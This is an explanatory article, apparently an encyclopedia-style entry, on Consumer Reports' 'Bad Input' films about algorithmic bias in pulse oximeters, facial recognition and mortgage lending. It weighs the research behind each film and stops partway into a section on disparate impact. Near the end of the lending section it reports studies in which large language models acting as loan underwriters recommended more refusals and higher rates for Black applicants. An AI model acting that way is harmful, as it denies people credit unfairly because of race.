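# "Bad Input": Consumer Reports' short films on algorithmic bias

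## What the films are, who made them and why

*Bad Input* is a series of three short documentaries about algorithmic bias, which occurs when a computer system's errors or decisions systematically harm one group of people more than another. Consumer Reports (CR), a US nonprofit best known for testing products, released the films on 2 May 2023 with the Kapor Foundation, a California philanthropy that works on race and technology. Alice Gu directed them. In the launch release, Consumer Reports (2023) described the subject as unfair practices that communities of color face, "often without their knowledge".

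The three *BAD INPUT* films run less than seventeen minutes in total. Consumer Reports' video pages list *Medical Devices* at 5:28, *Mortgage Lending* at 5:49 and *Facial Recognition* at 5:06. *Medical Devices* is about the pulse oximeter, a clip, usually worn on the finger, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and works less well on darker skin. *Mortgage Lending* is about redlining, the now illegal practice of denying or restricting loans in neighborhoods because of who lives there, and the possibility that lenders' software continues it. *Facial Recognition* is about software that identifies people by their features and what Consumer Reports calls "the surveillance of citizens" by corporations and governments.

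These problems are rather different. The oximeter is a fairly simple sensor, while the trouble with mortgage software lies mostly in the records it relies on. Surveillance would worry many people even if the cameras recognized every face equally well. In its account of the campaign, CR said it chose these topics because viewers' health, ability to build wealth, and privacy are at risk.

### The makers and the money

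CR, founded in 1936, tests products, surveys millions of consumers a year and campaigns for consumer protection. By 2023, its campaigns covered digital rights and financial fairness as well as safety.

The Kapor Foundation was a partner in the films and funded them. It belongs to the Kapor Center, a group in Oakland that also includes an investment firm and a science education program. Freada Kapor Klein and Mitch Kapor founded the center, according to the notes for Technically Human's *Bad Input* (2023), a podcast episode about the films. For years the foundation had mainly drawn attention to the lack of diversity in the technology industry. Its chief executive, Allison Scott, said in Axios' *New effort aims to craft policy to diversify tech* that it had not had "an explicit focus on policy". It gained that focus in November 2022, when it launched the Equitable Technology Policy Initiative.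 The paper behind the initiative, Kapor Center's *Equitable Technology Policy*, sets out nine policy areas, from computer science in schools to taxes on technology wealth. One is combating the harms of artificial intelligence and creating standards for it. The paper's opening list of harms includes the use of facial recognition in policing and biased algorithms that affect homeownership, so two of the three films took up subjects that were already on the funder's agenda.

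Gu came to the project from cinematography and advertising. According to Independent Lens' *From Cambodia to Southern California* (2021), she started as a director of photography, worked with Werner Herzog and Stacy Peralta, and shot Rory Kennedy's documentary about the surfer Laird Hamilton. The first feature she directed, *The Donut King* (2020), follows Ted Ngoy, a Cambodian refugee who built a donut empire on the West Coast. It won a special jury prize at South by Southwest. Her second feature, *Really Good Rejects*, came out in 2022. shots' *Director and DP Alice Gu signs with Good Times* lists Apple, Microsoft and the NFL among the brands she has worked for. Gu told Independent Lens that she had wanted *The Donut King* to be palatable despite its heavy material. CR similarly wanted the experts in *Bad Input* to reduce complicated subjects to "bite-sized information".

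The production company, Logan Industry, also grew out of *The Donut King*, whose producers founded it to make commercials, films and television. One of them, Jose Nuñez, told the trade publication SHOOTonline that he had made commercials with Gu for many years. CR's film page credits Logan Industry as the producer, but elsewhere CR says it produced the series with Kapor. CR probably commissioned and published the films, while Logan Industry did the practical work of making them.

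How much the films cost is unclear. The real estate news outlet Inman reported in *New video explores potential for AI bias in mortgage lending* (2023) that the foundation "provided backing", but gave no sum. The sum that appears in coverage of the partnership is the total for Kapor's whole policy initiative rather than a film budget, and the Kapor Center's *Equitable Technology Policy Initiative* page puts it at over $5.3 million. The money went to 14 organizations, according to The Plug's *Kapor Foundation Launches Initiative to Make Trillion-Dollar Tech Industry More Equitable*. One was CR's Digital Lab, its unit for consumer technology. Another was an institute at Brandeis University, which received $1 million over two years, according to the university's *Heller Institute Receives $1M to Fight Racial Bias in Tech*.

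The best evidence for CR's own share comes from tax filings. *Consumer Reports Inc*, Grantable's compilation of filings for 2022 to 2025, lists a single grant from the Mitchell Kapor Foundation to CR, of $40,000, under the year 2023. The listing doesn't connect that grant to the films, and Kapor may have paid for some of the work in other ways, such as by paying the production company directly. The $40,000 therefore can't be treated as the films' budget or as an upper limit on Kapor's funding. The grant makes Kapor the eleventh-largest of the 119 funders that Grantable records for the period, but it is only about a third of one percent of their combined $11.4 million, of which the Craig Newmark Foundation gave $5 million.

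### What the partners wanted

Both partners described the films as a way to educate people who would then press for change. Amira Dhalla, CR's director of impact partnerships and programs, said in the launch release that *Bad Input* explores how to begin addressing potential harms "with greater transparency and accountability". Lili Gangas, Kapor's chief technology community officer, said more explicitly that educating the public is "the first step towards advocating for more industry accountability". In the version of her statement that Inman printed, she also called for more oversight of the industry and more inclusive products.

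Kapor's policy initiative follows the same sequence. Its stated aims are first to raise awareness, then to build up organizations that can act, and finally to advocate collectively for new policy. In 2022, Gangas complained to The Plug that policymakers' urgency did not match the severity of the inequality.

CR also started with education because discrimination by software is hard to see, according to its *BAD INPUT* entry for the Shorty Awards, a digital media prize. Applicants can't see how a lender uses their data, so someone who is denied a mortgage may never learn that an old redlining practice had anything to do with it. CR chose video to make the problem visible.

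Viewers who learn from the films that algorithmic bias happens still can't tell whether it has happened to them, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not the software is biased. The pattern emerges only when someone compares many decisions, and an applicant has only one. This is presumably why CR paired the films with a petition to companies and a call for algorithmic audits. These audits are structured tests of a system for accuracy, bias or legal compliance, ideally done by someone independent of its maker.

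### How a bad input becomes a biased result

The title recalls an old programmers' saying, "garbage in, garbage out". On each film's page, CR says that "bad inputs in tech development lead to bad outcomes in the real world". "Input" covers several things here. In Consumer Reports' *BAD INPUT*, a post from the month of the release, CR blamed both flawed data and a failure to account for the diversity of people's lives. In a later post, Consumer Reports' *CR is a Silver Winner in the Third Annual Anthem Awards*, it added that many data sets are outdated and unrepresentative, and that some companies "simply replicate racist and biased systems". Kapor's policy paper also cites the lack of diversity in engineering teams. This would contribute mostly through the other causes, since a team whose members are all alike may be slower to notice who is missing from its tests.

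Unrepresentative testing is the simplest source of bias, and it can happen without ill will. A pulse oximeter measures how much light passes through the finger and uses a formula to convert that measurement into an oxygen level. Its maker develops the formula by comparing light readings with blood samples from volunteers. If nearly all the volunteers have light skin, the formula fits light skin. Pigment also absorbs light, so the same formula can be inaccurate for people with darker skin.

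An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. Suppose a company tries out a device on 900 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and the device gives a badly wrong reading for 1% of the first group and 10% of the second. That makes 9 errors plus 10, or 19 in 1,000. The company can truthfully advertise an error rate below 2%, while patients with dark skin run ten times the risk of the others. (These numbers are invented. The research on real oximeters belongs with the film about them.)

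Bias can also come from records of past discrimination. A lender might train a program on its old loan files to predict which applications its staff would have approved. If the staff used to turn down creditworthy applicants from Black neighborhoods, the program learns from those refusals as if they were correct and refuses similar people. More data of the same kind would not help the lender, whereas the oximeter's maker could fix a good part of its problem by recruiting the missing volunteers. Measuring the program's accuracy against the old files would not help either, because the more closely the program matches them, the more closely it repeats the staff's decisions.

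Some data look neutral but stand in for race. An insurer might never ask drivers about their race and still set prices partly by ZIP code. Because many American neighborhoods remain segregated, a surcharge on certain ZIP codes can fall mainly on Black or Latino drivers. Deleting race from the data doesn't remove this effect, and may make it harder to find, because the insurer no longer has the information it would need to check. This kind of case is also the most open to dispute. If thefts or crashes are more common in some areas, the insurer can reply that it is pricing risk. People can then dispute how much of the price difference the risk explains and whether another measure could assess risk with less harm.

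Michael Akinwumi, chief tech equity officer at the National Fair Housing Alliance and one of the interviewees, said in the launch release that algorithms "are like mirrors reflecting and magnifying bias and prejudices in their input". He traced the bad inputs to discriminatory policies and to business processes without adequate oversight, and recommended independent audits.

The mirror comparison suits the loan files very well, including the idea that the mirror magnifies, since a program can turn a habit that only some loan officers had into a rule for every applicant. It suits the oximeter less well, because the volunteers' blood and the light readings contain no prejudice. The device performs unequally because somebody left people out of the tests, and a viewer who took the comparison literally might look for a prejudiced person and miss the gap in the sample.

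### Who speaks in the films

CR's release names ten featured interviewees, and CR's post from the same month assigns eight of them to particular films. Inman's report adds the lawyer Jason Downs to the mortgage film and also places Timnit Gebru and Vinhcent Le in it. Neither the post nor Inman's report says which film Allison Scott appears in.

| Field | Interviewee | Position in May 2023 | Film |
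| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Thomas Valley | Professor of medicine, University of Michigan | *Medical Devices* |
| Finance | Melissa Koide | Chief executive of FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center | *Mortgage Lending* |
| Finance | Kareem Saleh | Founder and chief executive of FairPlay AI | *Mortgage Lending* |
| Law | Jason Downs | Partner at the law firm Brownstein | *Mortgage Lending* |
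| Law | Vinhcent Le | Senior legal counsel, The Greenlining Institute | *Facial Recognition*, *Mortgage Lending* |
| Technology and civil rights | Michael Akinwumi | Chief tech equity officer, National Fair Housing Alliance | *Mortgage Lending* |
| Technology and civil rights | Crystal Grant | Technology fellow, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | *Medical Devices* |
| Technology research | Timnit Gebru | Founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | *Facial Recognition*, *Mortgage Lending* |
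| Technology research | Chris Gilliard | Just Tech Fellow, Social Science Research Council | *Facial Recognition* |
| Philanthropy | Allison Scott | Chief executive, Kapor Foundation | |

Several of these people have a stake in what the films argue. Scott runs the foundation that helped pay for them. Saleh's company, FairPlay, sells lenders what Inman calls "fairness-as-a-service", software that checks lending models for bias and looks for fairer alternatives, so public worry about biased underwriting (a lender's assessment of whether to grant a loan and on what terms) is good for its business. FairPlay posted CR's announcement on its website under the title *Consumer Reports Launches Video Series in Partnership with Kapor Foundation*, alongside a plug for its fair lending analysis.

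Gebru's connection is easier to miss. GrantExec's *Mitchell Kapor Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's 2023 tax filing, lists $333,333 paid through another nonprofit to support DAIR. CR's release discloses that the Kapor initiative funded DAIR, but it introduces Gebru several paragraphs earlier as a "leading AI ethics researcher and activist" without mentioning the institute, so a reader who didn't already know she founded it would not connect the two. Akinwumi and Grant worked for organizations that joined CR's campaign as partners.

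This makes the number of experts who agree on screen weak evidence by itself, though it doesn't make what they say wrong. Most of them were on record about these problems because it is their job to work on them. Koide and Downs are probably the interviewees furthest from the campaign's message. Koide stressed in the release that about 50 million American adults have no usable credit assessment, and that complex algorithms with new kinds of data may help them get loans, provided that the data are right and humans oversee the models. Downs represents clients who face enforcement actions. The list includes no oximeter manufacturer, mortgage lender or facial recognition vendor.

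## The films on medical devices and facial recognition

*Medical Devices* and *Facial Recognition* cover tools whose mistakes can be checked. A blood test shows what an oximeter should have read, and an alibi can show that a face search picked the wrong person. This makes the claims in both films easier to test than most complaints about unfair software.

For the first film, Consumer Reports claimed that "poorly-designed sensors made the pandemic more deadly for people of color". The speakers are Thomas Valley and Crystal Grant. Valley co-wrote the 2020 study that drew wide attention to the problem, according to *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute.

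### How an oximeter misreads dark skin

An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger to a detector. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more infrared light when it holds oxygen and more red light when it doesn't. Skin and veins absorb light too, so the device uses the pulse to pick out the arteries. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the arteries and slightly changes how much light they absorb, while the skin and veins absorb a steady amount.

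FDA (2022), the transcript of a meeting between the US Food and Drug Administration and its outside advisers, gives the calculation. For each color, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC red ÷ DC red) ÷ (AC infrared ÷ DC infrared)

The device converts R to an oxygen level using a calibration curve, the formula its maker developed from volunteers' data. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.5 gives 97.5% and 0.8 gives 90%.

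Dividing by the steady part doesn't completely cancel out skin color, even though pigment doesn't pulse. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that pigment makes the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Suppose pigment lowers R by 5% (an invented figure). An R of 0.8 becomes 0.76, and the display shows 91% instead of 90%. At an R of 0.5, the same 5% drop raises the reading by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. In this example the error grows as the patient's oxygen level falls, which is the pattern clinical studies have reported.

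A curve based on light-skinned volunteers doesn't account for this. Including more varied volunteers would expose the error but not remove all of it, because a single curve for everybody has to be a compromise between skin tones. To reduce the error further, the device would have to estimate the pigment or measure in a way that pigment affects less.

For years manufacturers had little reason to check how accurate pulse oximeters were on dark skin. IHPI's *Pulse Oximeters are Less Accurate in Hospitalized Black Patients* (2022), a brief Valley contributed to, notes that the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing at least two people with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was more, so a company that tested ten people could meet the recommendation with two.

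Michael Sjoding, the Michigan lung specialist who led the 2020 study, told Sulaiman (2026) in the podcast episode *The pulse oximeter problem* that the light measurement itself is objective and that the bias seems to lie in how the device interprets it. If so, the term "algorithmic bias" fits, because the calibration curve is a rule that a small computer applies to everyone and that fails one group more often. But the device doesn't need AI and doesn't learn from its patients. The term also draws attention away from the optics, which are half of the problem.

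### Hidden low oxygen, late treatment and deaths

In 2020, when Detroit's hospitals overflowed with Covid patients, some went to the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Sjoding noticed that their oximeter readings sometimes didn't match their blood tests, Harris reported for NPR that December in *Oxygen-Detecting Devices Give Misleading Readings In People With Dark Skin*. Sjoding and colleagues, including Valley, then searched the hospital's records for oximeter readings and arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other, and found them for 1,333 white and 276 Black patients who were receiving oxygen.

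The team took the cases in which the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, a range that would usually reassure a doctor, and counted how often the blood sample showed less than 88%, a hidden lack of oxygen that doctors call occult hypoxemia. This happened in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%, so the problem existed before Covid.

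These rates come from patients sick enough for a doctor to order an arterial blood test, so they shouldn't be applied to people at home with a mild illness. The gap also varies. In veterans' hospitals, according to IHPI, low oxygen went undetected in 19.6% of Black patients and 15.6% of white patients.

Valley later helped pool the evidence in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024), which combined 15 studies with a total of 207,464 hospital patients. It found that hidden low oxygen was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in white ones. Counted by readings, as in the Michigan study, the ratio was 2.31, compared with roughly three in Michigan. For Asian, Latino, Indigenous and other patients together, it was 1.39, counted by patients. All 15 studies had a moderate risk of bias, mainly because they relied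 on old records with little information about the devices used. Still, their results point in the same direction, and I see no good reason to doubt it.

Misreadings could plausibly lead to worse treatment, particularly for Covid. Doctors used oxygen levels to decide who needed a hospital bed, extra oxygen or drugs such as dexamethasone, so a reading a few points too high could keep a patient from qualifying for treatment. Parr and colleagues cite studies that linked differences in oximeter performance to differences between Black and white Covid patients in who received oxygen and drugs. But after assessing all the evidence on treatment, they concluded only that Black patients with undetected low oxygen "may" fare worse than white ones, and they use "may" only for low-certainty evidence.

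Deaths are even harder to attribute to wrong readings. Patients whose low oxygen goes unnoticed are more likely to suffer organ failure and to die in the hospital, according to the IHPI brief. Poor circulation could explain some of this association, because it disturbs the readings and is also a sign of severe illness. Sjoding accepts that differences in circulation probably account for part of the racial gap in accuracy as well. The FDA searched some 22 years of incident reports and found 99 deaths in which a wrong reading might have played a part, but the reports held too little information to tell, according to the FDA transcript. The search doesn't rule out a link either, because hospitals report only some incidents and a doctor who trusts a wrong reading doesn't know there is anything to report.

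CR's "more deadly" therefore goes further than the research. The sensors missed low oxygen more often in Black patients and probably delayed treatment for some. It would be surprising if none of those delays caused a death, but these studies don't establish that any did.

### Newer tests and the FDA's draft

Most of the early studies used race as a stand-in for skin color and relied on past hospital records. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) avoided both weaknesses in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They measured the skin of 903 intensive care patients in England with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records color, and took 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings during the study. The five oximeters they tested were cheap fingertip models that the National Health Service (NHS) had given to Covid patients to use at home.

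At the same true oxygen level, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Such small differences matter because people act on cutoffs, though Sjoding told Sulaiman that earlier researchers had seen similar ones and thought them too small to matter. The NHS told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the worst of the five devices showed more than 94% in about 62% of readings on dark skin, compared with 27% on light skin. Across the five devices, the rate of such misses was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin.

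The choice of device also mattered a great deal. The best device for dark skin had a miss rate of 7.6% on it, so a dark-skinned patient using that oximeter was safer than a light-skinned patient using the worst one. False alarms were less common on dark skin. At high oxygen levels all five devices read too low, so the upward shift in readings on dark skin could make them more accurate. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin.

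Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation may have made the errors larger than they would be at home. According to the review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies found no effect of skin color. The largest of the nine enrolled 400 patients, but only one had dark skin, so it could hardly have found a difference.

Part of the difficulty is how manufacturers score their devices. They use accuracy root mean square, or Arms, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the oximeter and the blood test. Arms combines random scatter with systematic error, and the scatter usually contributes more. If readings scatter by 2.5 points and have no systematic error, Arms is 2.5. A systematic error of one point raises it only to the square root of 2.5² + 1², or about 2.7. A buyer would barely notice that change,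 but the one-point error could decide whether a patient goes to the hospital. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a sensor cleared in July 2026 achieves an Arms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That's a good score, but it can't rule out a gap like the one Martin and colleagues found.

The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends stricter tests, with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired readings. At least a quarter of the volunteers would be in each of three skin-tone groups, a large improvement on two people in ten. The FDA also asks manufacturers to show that their devices perform about equally well across those groups, which an overall Arms score cannot measure.

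The draft still has gaps. A device could pass with a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin. Martin and colleagues, who measured differences up to that size, suggest a tighter limit. The volunteers are healthy, but Sjoding suspects that illness magnifies the error. MedTech Dive points out that the draft leaves out "general wellness" oximeters, which include many sold in pharmacies and online. Better tests for new products also do little about old ones, and ECRI's *National patient safety organization urges action to ensure pulse oximeters work* calls for reviews that would also catch unequal performance in devices the FDA has already cleared.

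None of this is in force. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and even final guidance of this kind is only a recommendation. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA put finishing it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which is for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources.

### Facial recognition and false matches

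Consumer Reports says *Facial Recognition* explores the "widespread digital surveillance enabled by our connected consumer devices" and what happens to innocent people caught in "digital dragnets", which are searches that cover everyone in order to find a particular person. The speakers are Timnit Gebru, Chris Gilliard and Vinhcent Le. Gilliard had already written about "luxury surveillance", a term for tracking devices that people buy for themselves.

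Gebru co-wrote the best-known study of bias in face software, *Gender Shades* (2018), with Joy Buolamwini. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7% of cases, and that of lighter-skinned men in at most 0.8%. The study changed how people talked about the technology, but guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying them, so the study doesn't measure how often police software picks the wrong suspect.

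In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 algorithms identified people, using about 18 million photographs. It focused mainly on false matches, in which the software wrongly reports that two photographs show the same person. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When the software searched a large collection of mugshots, African American women had the highest false match rates. The algorithms differed widely, though, and some showed no detectable gap between groups in searches.

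Skin color can't be the whole explanation. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of software that police use to search the national database. At one low setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Skin color alone doesn't explain why the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

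"Setting" here means a cutoff, like the 94% on an oximeter. The software scores how alike two faces are, and an operator decides how high a score counts as a match. If two unrelated Black women tend to get a higher score than two unrelated white men, the same cutoff produces more false matches among the women. Raising the cutoff for everyone reduces false matches but makes the software miss more of the people police are looking for.

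Even a very low error rate causes trouble in a big enough search. Suppose police compare a suspect's face with one million photographs, the suspect isn't among them, and the false match rate is one in a million. On average the search produces one false match:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

The chance of at least one false match is about 63%. If the rate were ten times higher, one in 100,000, as it might be for a group the software handles badly, the software would match ten innocent people on average, and at least one false match would be almost certain. If the suspect is in the collection and the software finds the right photograph, about one match in two is correct at the lower rate and one in eleven at the higher. Real collections are mixed, and software mostly confuses people of similar age, sex and ancestry, so the true increase depends on who is in the collection. Many police systems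 also use no cutoff and return the closest faces they have, so an investigator always gets a list of names.

That is roughly how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020. Somebody had stolen watches from a shop, and a face search using a blurry still from the security video returned Williams's old driver's license photograph. Police put the photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security consultant, who had seen only the video and picked Williams. This added very little confirmation, since the software had chosen the photograph because the face resembled the one in the video. Police arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests based on a face search alone.

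The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025, nearly all of Black people. The New York Times reported another that August, of a man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described. These counts are minimums, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. But the arrests can't all be blamed on biased algorithms, because in several of them officers had skipped basic checks, such as asking where the suspect was at the time of the crime.

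The film's concern about innocent people is well founded, although the known wrongful arrests are few and bad police work contributed to them. Better software and stricter procedure would both help. Supporters of the technology can fairly point out that eyewitnesses also make mistakes and that an accurate search might clear a wrongly accused person.

Greater accuracy doesn't address the separate objection to surveillance. In November 2022 a New Jersey lawyer, Kelly Conlon, took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall in New York. Facial recognition cameras at the entrance correctly identified her, and guards turned her away because her law firm was suing a company under the same ownership as the hall, though she wasn't working on the case. People who complain about oximeters would be satisfied if the devices worked equally well on all skin, but a perfect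 face search would still have kept Conlon out, and it would make it easier to follow people to a protest or a clinic. Preventing such uses requires limits on who may run a search and for what purpose.

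## The film on mortgage lending

Bias in lending is harder to prove than bias in a sensor such as an oximeter, whose readings can be checked against a blood test. When a lender refuses a mortgage, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Even so, Consumer Reports says *Mortgage Lending* is about how discriminatory practices are "alive and well in the digital era". The speakers agree that software can discriminate but disagree on what lenders should do about it.

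Michael Akinwumi recommends independent audits. Melissa Koide is more hopeful about the software, and thinks it could help people whom lenders can't score if it has new kinds of data and human oversight. Kareem Saleh wants better fairness tools. According to Inman, he says in the film that his parents had trouble getting a loan after they came from North Africa in the 1970s, and that lenders can't have "underwriting for the digital age and fairness tools for the Stone Age". He wants lenders to ask whether an algorithm could be fairer, what that would cost, and whether the people they rejected got a second look. Jason Downs wants people to check the data for bias at the start and audit the algorithm periodically, and he doubts that technology is "necessarily the solution".

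Saleh's and Downs's proposals differ the most. A loan officer who rereads one file may catch a mistake in it but can't see how a model treats 50,000 people, and a computer is better suited to comparing hundreds of possible models. But no program can decide how much extra risk a lender should accept to approve more people. Although the two remedies could work together, a lender would still have to decide which to follow when the software and the loan officer disagree. Human judgment has a poor record here, since people were responsible for redlining. Koide's proposal to use data on rent or cash flow could help someone without a credit history, but it could also give lenders a new way to penalize people for being poor.

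### How redlining could reach a computer

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew red lines around neighborhoods with many Black or immigrant residents and rated them hazardous for lenders. Congress outlawed the practice in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, but racial disparities in lending persisted. According to *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found in 1988 that Atlanta lenders made five times as many loans in white neighborhoods as in Black ones, even when applicants earned the same.

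Redlining can still affect a mortgage decision today, even if the lender never looks at a map. For many American families a house is the main store of wealth, and parents who couldn't buy one had less to pass on. The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) calls the wealth gap between white and Black families one of the country's most important problems. Two people with the same salary might want the same $300,000 house. One has $60,000, partly from parents who own their home, and borrows 80% of the price. The other has $15,000 and has to borrow 95%. Software with no data on race or family history will correctly rate the second loan as riskier, because a smaller fall in house prices would leave the house worth less than the loan.

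Credit scores can have a similar effect. A long record of repaying lenders raises a score, and people whose families had little access to banks are less likely to have that record. Traditional credit assessments also left out rent payments, according to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning*, so a tenant who had paid on time for twenty years could look like someone with no credit history.

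Property values matter because the house is the lender's security. If decades without loans have held down prices in a neighborhood, owners there have less equity to borrow against, and a low appraisal can stop a purchase even after the software has approved the loan. A lender could also use location directly, by putting ZIP codes into a model or by choosing where to open branches and advertise.

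Brian Vines, an investigative reporter at Consumer Reports, said in a report on the website of News4JAX, a Florida television station, "The information used in redlining has largely been fed into new algorithms." That is a much stronger claim than Consumer Reports makes on its page for the film, where it says algorithms "may continue to perpetuate" biased practices.

For most mortgages, Vines's claim is wrong if taken literally. Lenders run the vast majority of applications through one of three automated underwriting systems. Two belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and the third to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), a study by Federal Reserve economists, these systems are not allowed to use race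 or stand-ins for it such as neighborhood or ZIP code. Fannie Mae keeps its algorithm secret but publishes the factors it considers, which include missed payments, debts, savings and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The systems also predict whether borrowers will fall behind on their payments, rather than learning to copy loan officers' past decisions.

Redlining could still have shaped applicants' savings and debts. Bhutta and colleagues accept that past discrimination explains part of the difference between groups. This supports CR's "may", but it isn't evidence that anyone put the old maps or records into software.

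### How much of the gap is discrimination?

The best-known evidence for the film's case is an analysis that Martinez published in 2021 for The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet. Martinez narrowed more than 17 million applications from 2019 to about 2.4 million from people seeking a conventional loan, one the government doesn't insure, to buy a home to live in. A statistical model with 17 variables, including income, debt, loan size and type of lender, estimated that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as otherwise similar white applicants. The ratio was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In Chicago, it was 2.5 for Black applicants.

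These are ratios of odds, which look somewhat larger than ratios of ordinary rates. If lenders refuse 10% of white applicants, the odds of refusal are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.2, which is a refusal rate of about 17%, still much higher than 10%.

The lending industry objected immediately. In *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* (2021), the Mortgage Bankers Association criticized the analysis for leaving out credit scores, credit histories and the government-backed loans meant for people with low scores and small down payments. The criticism about scores was fair, since the median score among applicants for conforming conventional loans (those that meet Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards) was 35 points lower for Black people than for white people. But Martinez could hardly have included scores, because the government collects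 them and withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. The public data also omit the underwriting software's recommendations, so the analysis couldn't separate the software's part in a refusal from the loan officer's.

Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, which included credit scores and the software's recommendations. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. Among applicants with the same recommendation from the software, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points when the economists also compared people with similar credit scores, debts, down payments and incomes at the same lender. A well-known study from the early 1990s, which also used detailed financial records, had found a gap of about 8 points.

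Some of those 2 points may not be discrimination either, because lenders have information missing from the records, such as an applicant's cash reserves. To test this, the economists measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. This could be because minority applicants more often fall short on the missing factors and strict lenders weigh those factors more heavily, though strict lenders might also be more biased. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022), which also used the scores, likewise warns that studies without them may overstate the gap.

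This is evidence against reading the 1.8 as a measure of lenders' prejudice, but it doesn't settle the film's argument. Bhutta and colleagues asked whether lenders treat people with the same finances differently because of race. If redlining left a family with less money, comparing it only with families that have similarly little money removes that effect from the estimate. If every lender had followed the software, the gap between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points. The software passes on nearly all of the inequality in people's finances, and the study doesn't establish whether every factor the software uses is justified.

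The same figures don't support Downs's remedy of adding a person to make the decision fairer. Human underwriters made the final decisions on these loans, and they were more likely to overrule the software against minority applicants and in favor of white ones. For the reasons above, this doesn't prove that they were prejudiced.

Lenders can also approve everybody and charge some people more. Robert Bartlett and colleagues studied this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee loans against default for a fee that depends mainly on the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house. The guarantee leaves lenders with almost no default risk, so risk can't justify charging different rates to two borrowers with the same fee. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year on these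 and FHA loans. An early draft reported that online lenders discriminated 40% less than traditional ones. In the published version, the rate gap at online lenders was about the same as at traditional ones on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller only on some FHA loans. Software can set higher rates for people who are unlikely to shop around, even if no one at the lender meets them.

The difference per borrower seems small, at least in recent years. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic ones, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

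Newer studies have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as underwriters. Donald Bowen and colleagues gave them real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. Instructing the models to be unbiased closed the gap in approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white person. Their models, which anyone can download, showed no racial gap in approvals but still contained information linked to race. The two tests used different models and signaled race differently, so they don't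 establish that the problem is going away. Lenders don't normally rely on language models alone to judge credit risk.

### Disparate impact and the search for a fairer model

A rule that is neutral on its face can harm one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. Dividing the lower approval rate by the higher gives the usual measure:

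60% ÷ 80% = 0.75

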